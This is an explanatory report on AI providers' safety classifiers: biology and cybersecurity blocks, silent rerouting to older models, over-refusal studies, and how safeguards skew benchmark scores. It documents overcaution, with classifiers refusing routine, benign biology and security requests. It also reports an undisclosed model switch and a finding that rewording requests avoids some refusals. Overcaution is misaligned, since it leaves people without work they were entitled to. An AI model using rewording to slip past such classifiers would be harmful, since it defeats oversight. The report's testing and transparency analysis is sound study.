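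The firm can reduce this risk by giving each end user a fixed code in the `safety_identifier` field. OpenAI can then limit a single user, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string that hides the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, the firm can use a session ID, but a visitor who opens a new session would then look like a new person.

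Developers have to send the identifier separately to each of OpenAI's interfaces, so a firm that added it only to text requests would still be missing it from its voice product. One identifier for each hospital would also be too broad, since one employee's requests could cause all of their colleagues to lose access.

OpenAI's documentation gives a seven-day period for both cybersecurity and biology, but with different meanings. In cybersecurity, a temporary limit lasts seven days. In biology, an organisation usually has seven days to stop the risky requests after OpenAI starts returning errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue after that, the organisation loses access to the model. A firm that confuses the two might wait for the biology errors to stop and lose its access.

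The biology rules are also harsher on individuals. After what OpenAI considers a high-confidence violation, every future request with that user's identifier fails, and OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. A customer could give a wrongly blocked pharmacist a new identifier, but OpenAI expects customers to stop blocked users from returning through new accounts. A permanent block with no way to correct a mistake is hard to justify, especially since OpenAI promises human review before it limits individual users in cybersecurity.

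It isn't clear which models the biology rules cover. OpenAI's page describes the rules in terms of GPT-5, but its sample code uses GPT-6.1 Terra. A cautious developer would assume the rules apply to newer models too.

A customer who believes OpenAI has issued an account warning by mistake can appeal through the link in the warning email or, if the email is missing, through OpenAI's appeal form. For a mistaken block, OpenAI asks for the exact message, model, time and request ID, and a short description of the task that leaves out confidential details. The firm should log these details automatically. It should also make sure someone reads the inbox that receives the warnings, because the seven days may start on a Friday evening.

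### Fall back, stop, or start with another model

A firm can make this decision separately for each kind of request, in this order:

1. If blocks are routine and a less restricted model passes the firm's tests, use that model from the start.
2. If blocks are occasional, fall back automatically, provided the firm has tested the fallback model on this work and would catch a wrong answer before it did harm.
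3. Otherwise, stop and ask a person.

No fixed percentage of blocked requests counts as routine, but comparing costs gives some guidance. If Fable 5 blocks half of a laboratory's uncached 100,000-token biology requests, the firm pays an average of $1.25 in input per request under the current rules. Sending every request straight to Opus 5, which already answers the blocked half, would cost $0.50 per request. Fable is worth the extra money only if its answers to the other half are much better than Opus's would be.

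The newest alternative may be more restricted than an older one. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 is cheaper than Opus 5 but has stricter biology classifiers, and the questions they block go to Opus 5. A virology laboratory should therefore start with Opus 5. For exploit work, both models may fall back to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards, so a penetration tester is likely to need verified access.

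If a long coding task is very likely to trigger the cyber classifier, the firm may also get better work by giving all of it to Opus, the less restricted model, from the start. The Terminal-Bench results for Fable 5 suggested that Opus may do worse when it takes over partway through a task than when it does the whole task.

Automatic fallback suits most other programming, because the firm can run its usual tests on the code whichever model wrote it.

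The software should pause before actions that are hard to undo, even if the fallback model is good. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed tool call against the approved scope and hold uncertain ones for a person to approve. If no reviewer is available, the action shouldn't go ahead. The hospital firm could apply the same rule to a blocked question about a dose. If the specialist has gone home, the software should display a message that it has no answer and give the on-call pharmacist's number.

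## Checking stated policy against what users observe

The hospital software firm now has a record of every block its users encounter, but it can't tell from that record alone whether Anthropic and OpenAI describe their safeguards accurately. If a provider says blocks are rare and the firm sees dozens a day, the provider may be wrong, or the firm's users may ask about the subjects the provider restricts. To find out which, the firm has to design a test for a particular claim.

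### Turning a claim into a test

The first step is to record the provider's exact claim and what is being counted. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all." The figure is a share of all users' sessions, each of which may contain one request or a hundred. A pharmacist who gets a fallback in three sessions in a row hasn't disproved it. Her experience is consistent with another statement in the same announcement, that Fable would fall back on most biology and chemistry requests.

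The tester then needs prompts on both sides of the stated line that are alike in every other way. If the restricted prompts are also longer or more technical, the tester can't tell which difference triggered the classifier. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) has 47 sets of three matched prompts about protein design. In one set, all three prompts request the same steps to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the first, a tuberculosis protein in the second, and a bacterial toxin on the US list of controlled agents in the third.

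Matching is harder in cybersecurity, where changing one word can change the whole task. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes each request by five features: how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how difficult the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A tester could vary one feature and keep the others as close as possible. To check Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1, for instance, a firm could ask the model to find a flaw in some source code, which the rule allows, and then to write an exploit for the same flaw, which it forbids.

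The firm should send only a few restricted prompts, since a provider could mistake a long series of them for an attempted jailbreak and limit the account.

Each prompt needs several trials on different days. If a classifier blocks a prompt 30% of the time, a single trial misses the problem 70% of the time, and even five trials all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The firm should also repeat the set in every product it uses, because an app, an API and a cloud platform may run different classifiers on the same day.

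Everything else in the request has to stay the same, including the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer sends with each request. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on a smaller set of questions. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models they tested, but by 27 to 87 points for the other models. A tester who rewrote the system prompt halfway through could easily mistake the effect for a change of policy.

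Finally, the tester records which model answered and sorts the failures by cause. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures before judging the content of any answer. They identified Anthropic's blocks by the stop reason `refusal`, and OpenAI's and xAI's blocks by fixed phrases in the returned text. A judge model then read the remaining runs and labelled those in which the main model itself had declined. This method may not work for Fable 5, because Anthropic told developers in June that the model's own refusals have the same stop reason as blocks.

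Ordinary faults can lower the measured block rate. About 10% of the 5,136 runs in that study produced nothing usable, and the researchers counted those runs as not blocked. If a provider blocks 40 of 100 runs and another 10 crash, the block rate is 40% of all runs but 44% of the runs that didn't crash.

### How an average can mislead

The following numbers are invented, but they fit Anthropic's launch claim.

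| Who is using Fable | Share of all sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 3% | 2.9% |
| *All users* | *100%* | | *4.7%* |

The provider correctly states that more than 95% of sessions have no fallback, but a biologist can hardly use the model. Biologists account for so few sessions that their fallbacks have little effect on the average.

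The total fallback rate can also fall for a bad reason. If most of the biologists give up and account for only 0.5% of sessions, the total falls from 4.7% to 3.4%, even though the classifier hasn't changed and the remaining biologists fare just as badly. A provider that reported only the total could truthfully say that the fallback rate had dropped by more than a quarter.

The share affected is higher if we count users instead of sessions. Someone outside biology who has 20 sessions a month, each with a 3% chance of a fallback, has a 46% chance of seeing at least one that month (1 − 0.97²⁰). A service with fallbacks in under 5% of sessions can therefore affect nearly half of its ordinary users each month.

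A customer can't check the launch figure with its own data, because its users aren't a random sample of all users. It would also struggle to measure its own rate precisely. If the hospital firm sees fallbacks in 12 of 200 sessions, its measured rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. The launch figure also went out of date quickly, because Anthropic's stricter cyber classifier of 1 July probably raised the rate for programmers.

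### GPT-5.2 in the Codex logs

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a subscriber who had been using the model since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging in Codex and posted a log entry on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The log entry listed an older model, `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, as the model that completed the request.

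OpenAI had given some warning. A discussion started by usefulposter quotes its announcement of Trusted Access for Cyber, which said that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity and that people doing security-related work "may be impacted by these mitigations." The quoted passage doesn't mention that users could be switched to a different model. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that OpenAI was putting high-risk cybersecurity uses behind extra safeguards, but that would have done little to prepare an ordinary programmer for a switch.

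OpenAI's documentation page *Cyber Safety* is much clearer. It explains that classifiers send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 and that the systems may mistake other work for security work. The page is undated and already mentions the first notices about rerouting, so it doesn't show that OpenAI explained the switch before users found it.

A bug seems to have caused some of the rerouting. One commenter in the discussion said, without giving a source, that a bug had wrongly flagged users for cyber abuse and that OpenAI had since fixed it. On its page, OpenAI says only that it may occasionally flag legitimate or unrelated activity.

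OpenAI also promised on the page that affected accounts could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining Trusted Access. The subscriber reported that the rerouting returned even after they had verified their identity. If the report is right, this is the clearest mismatch in this case between OpenAI's stated policy and what a user saw. However, the report comes from one person, and the fault could also have caused the rerouting to return.

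On its page, OpenAI forecast that "a very small portion of traffic" would be rerouted, but it didn't give the number of people affected. At that time OpenAI mostly applied its checks to whole accounts, so a small portion of requests could mean a small group of people who lost the model for all their work. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

OpenAI first notified users of a switch in an alpha version of Codex's command-line tool, and expected to add notices to its other products within days. A user in OpenAI's forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quoted this plan and complained that "your choice is not really your choice." By 30 April, Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) described a notice as a normal part of the process. In the meantime, most users could discover a switch only by reading logs or noticing that the model had become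 slower or worse.

OpenAI's written policy allowed the rerouting, so the main failures were rerouting the wrong users and not telling them. The log named the model that answered, so a user who suspected rerouting could check within minutes. That would have been impossible with the safeguard that Anthropic hid in Fable 5 four months later.

### Basic biology questions in June and July

Soon after Fable 5 came out, a reporter asked it to break down some types of cancer and explain how cancer misinformation spreads online. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude switched to Opus 4.8 and told her so before answering. According to the notice, Fable flagged messages on most cybersecurity or biology topics and might flag "safe, normal content as well."

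The complaints resumed when Fable returned on 1 July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected examples that users had posted on X. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, posted a screenshot in which Fable appeared to refuse a question about the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Other users had trouble with questions about caterpillars and mitochondria. The mitochondria question got a basic answer and a notice that safeguards had flagged it, so "refuses" is too strong for at least some of these cases.

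People post ridiculous-looking blocks much more often than normal answers, so these examples can't show how often blocks happen. They can still help check whether a particular kind of block happens at all. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist suggested that a history of interest in biology could plausibly be enough to get every question refused. The firm could easily test this by sending the same harmless question from a new account and from one whose memory is full of biology, repeating it enough times to tell a real difference from chance.

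Fable's behaviour mostly matched Anthropic's stated policy. The company had said at launch that most biology requests would fall back, and a question about types of cancer is a biology request. A question about how misinformation spreads is mainly about the media, so blocking it looks like a false positive even under the broad rule, but the notice also warned of false positives.

Anthropic's wording was less accurate. Its launch announcement said that "sometimes benign requests will trigger our classifiers", but a biology student's benign requests were normally blocked. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched with "almost all biology queries blocked". That description better matches what the testers saw, and Anthropic should have given it to customers in June.

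The marketing differed most from what users observed. The launch announcement said the new model had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, produced molecular biology hypotheses that Anthropic's scientists preferred about 80% of the time, and carried out more than a week of largely autonomous genomics research. Anthropic correctly credited these results to Mythos 5, but almost none of the announcement's readers could use Mythos 5, and the model they could use would redirect this kind of work to Opus. No sentence in the announcement was false, but a biologist who skimmed the results and bought a subscription would have been disappointed on the first day.

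### What studies of over-refusal have measured

*Over-refusal* means declining requests that a sensible policy would allow. Studies of it give more reliable numbers than screenshots do, but their samples differ too much to compare their rates directly.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), the main cybersecurity study here, uses conversations from an approved competition in which people defend computer systems, so every request had a legitimate purpose.

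| Study | What the researchers sent | Systems tested | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 routine biology tasks, three times each | 16 pairings of a model with agent software | 7% to 74% |
| Weidener and colleagues | 141 protein-design prompts, five times each | 19 models | Under 1% to about 95% |
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | 2,390 conversations from defenders | Three models | 6.6% to 19.5% |

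Wintermute and colleagues adapted their routine tasks from published research. In one, the user asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which is similar to work on antivenom. Refusals were most common with Opus models. Across the study, the providers' filters caused far more refusals than the models themselves. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

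The researchers also wrote 46 tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that turns out to be toxic when the model inspects the attached file. Most systems refused these less often than the routine tasks, but the design favoured this result, because the researchers had deliberately kept alarming words out of the hazardous tasks while the routine ones were full of them. The stronger evidence is that systems which refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. A system that understood the biology should be able to refuse more of the hazardous tasks without refusing more of the routine ones.

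The refusal rate in RefusalBench depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. Across all models and prompts, outright and evasive refusals made up 30% of responses. Including empty or off-topic replies raises the figure to 32%, and also including partial answers that leave out important details raises it to 47%. A provider could therefore accurately report 30% and a critic 47% from the same data.

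Weidener and colleagues also argue that a refusal rate alone says little about whether a model refuses the right things. They use a measure called Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20, from xAI, scored highest at 0.787 but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at spotting dual-use prompts, which means it refused more of the benign ones.

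However, a low *J* doesn't show that a provider broke its own policy. Fable's policy since August has been to block molecular design, whether the target is a human protein or a toxin. A classifier that followed this policy perfectly would refuse nearly everything in the benchmark and score close to 0. The measure also counts refusing to design a protein that binds to a toxin as correct, although such a protein might be an antidote.

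In the cybersecurity study, models refused 291 of the 2,390 conversations (12.2%). They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. The researchers conclude that the models react to vocabulary more than to intent, and saying that the work was authorised didn't remove the effect. But if these two groups make up the whole sample, only about 5% of requests contained the words, and roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests without them. In that case, a security team could avoid some refusals by rewording its requests, but it would still face most of them.

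These three studies don't test Fable's current classifiers, so they can't confirm or refute what Anthropic says about them. Repeated measurements would be more useful, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, has a public tracker for them. Its 542 prompts include 144 that models should always answer, some of them general questions about risky subjects. The tracker reports how often models answer those and how often they refuse the dangerous ones. If a provider loosened its classifier too far, the first rate would rise and the second would fall.

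### How safeguards change benchmark scores

Publishing a benchmark score is also a claim about what customers will get, and the score depends on how blocked tasks are counted. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and fails 30, and a classifier blocks the other 10. Counting the blocked tasks as failures gives a score of 60%, and leaving them out gives 67%. If a fallback model solves half of the blocked tasks, the combined score for the two models is 65%.

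Fable 5's score depended heavily on how blocked questions were counted. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two scores for the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second best of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When blocked questions were counted as wrong, the score fell to 55.56%, which put it in 94th place.

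The gap of 37.6 points consists entirely of questions that Fable's safeguards blocked and Opus then got right, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. Fable therefore answered at most 62.4% of the questions, and must have got at least 89% of those right. The 55.56% score is a fair warning to a science teacher who plans to use Fable without a fallback, but a very poor measure of the underlying model's ability.

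Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. As with the session average, averaging across many subjects hid a collapse in a few. Vals AI also reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, which supports describing the launch policy with the words "almost all".

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports that Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. On tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, slightly above the 15.8% that Opus achieved when it took the test by itself. The Terminal-Bench results had suggested that Opus does worse when it takes over partway through. These figures don't show that problem, although the diverted tasks may have been easier than average.

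The published figures from this test are slightly inconsistent. About 35% of tasks reportedly triggered a refusal, which would imply a combined score of about 21%, but the reported score is 22%. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks or counted refusals differently, but readers can't tell without the task-level results.

The evaluators also had to check the logs to find out which model had answered, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified test because that would have meant letting Anthropic keep the test's secret questions for 30 days.

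Anthropic's tables mix the scoring methods too. In a note to its Fable 5.1 results, Anthropic states that blocked tasks scored zero for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, blocked tasks scored zero only for Fable 5. In all other cases, including Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, Opus models completed the blocked tasks. Some of Fable 5.1's improvement over Fable 5 on AutomationBench may therefore come from the scoring. Readers of the note can allow for this, but they can't correct the scores without knowing how many tasks Anthropic's safeguards blocked.

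These scores can mislead governments as well as customers. David Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, told Business Insider that frequent switches to a weaker model could lead policymakers to underestimate what the strongest models can do. A table showing scores with and without safeguards would prevent this and take almost no extra work, because providers already test models without safeguards to judge how dangerous they are.

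### Can an outsider verify which model answered?

So far, every check on which model answered has relied on the model name in the provider's log, which showed the switch to GPT-5.2 in February. A dishonest provider could return the name the customer expected, so researchers have looked for ways to identify a model from its answers.

Customers can't easily check which model answered them, because they see only text and a dishonest provider can mix answers from two models or recognise a test and send it to the advertised model (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). The best methods also need something to compare the answers with. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs a copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely it is to produce each answer, which requires the model's weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is also limited to open-weight models. Anthropic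 and OpenAI don't publish the weights of Fable or Astra, so customers can't use either method on them.

*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the official API by looking at the limits of what each model knows, which doesn't require access to the weights. A hospital that buys Claude through an unfamiliar reseller could use a method like this to check that it gets the same model Anthropic sells. But the method treats Anthropic's own service as the standard, so it can't show whether Anthropic is serving the right model.

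Occasional substitution is especially hard to catch. If a provider replaces 1% of answers at random, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no replacements. Safeguards are easier to test because they depend on the subject. A tester who suspects that a provider secretly weakens answers about bacteria can concentrate on that subject and compare the quality of the answers with those to matched questions on another subject. Even then, poor answers about bacteria might just mean that the model is bad at microbiology.

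### Claims that only the provider can check

| Claim | What an outsider can do | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback | Measure its own sessions | Fallback rates by field, with the number of sessions and users |
| OpenAI rerouted a very small portion of Codex traffic | Find its own cases in the logs | The number of accounts affected, and for how long |
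| Biology fallbacks fell by 85%, or cyber interventions by 60% | Repeat a fixed set of prompts before and after the change | Error rates of both classifiers on the same traffic |
| A hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic | Look for unexplained drops in quality | An independent inspection of the systems that run the model |

Publishing rates by field would help customers most. A genetics lab could look up the rate for genetics before it bought anything, and the rate would stay meaningful even if other customers left. Providers should also show how much the rate varies between organisations, for example by giving it for the typical customer and for the worst-affected 5%. These figures would not expose any individual customer's requests, as long as providers left out groups with only a few members.

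Providers have a better reason to withhold false-negative rates. Knowing that a classifier misses 20% of requests about a particular technique would help an attacker. A single rate for all restricted biology would help much less, and customers need it to interpret a claim like the 85% fall in biology fallbacks.

An independent tester could measure both error rates by running a secret set of benign and restricted requests on each new version of a classifier and publishing only the totals. Wintermute and colleagues already restrict access to most of their tasks for safety reasons, which also makes it harder for a provider to train a classifier to pass them. The tester would need the provider's permission to send restricted requests and a promise that its prompts would not end up in training data.

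An auditor can't use even a good secret test set to measure how often real customers are blocked, because only the provider sees real traffic. The auditor would have to draw a random sample from the provider's records and check how many requests were blocked. Anthropic's 30-day records of Fable traffic would make this possible. OpenAI could answer the main open question about February without an auditor by publishing how many accounts it wrongly sent to GPT-5.2.
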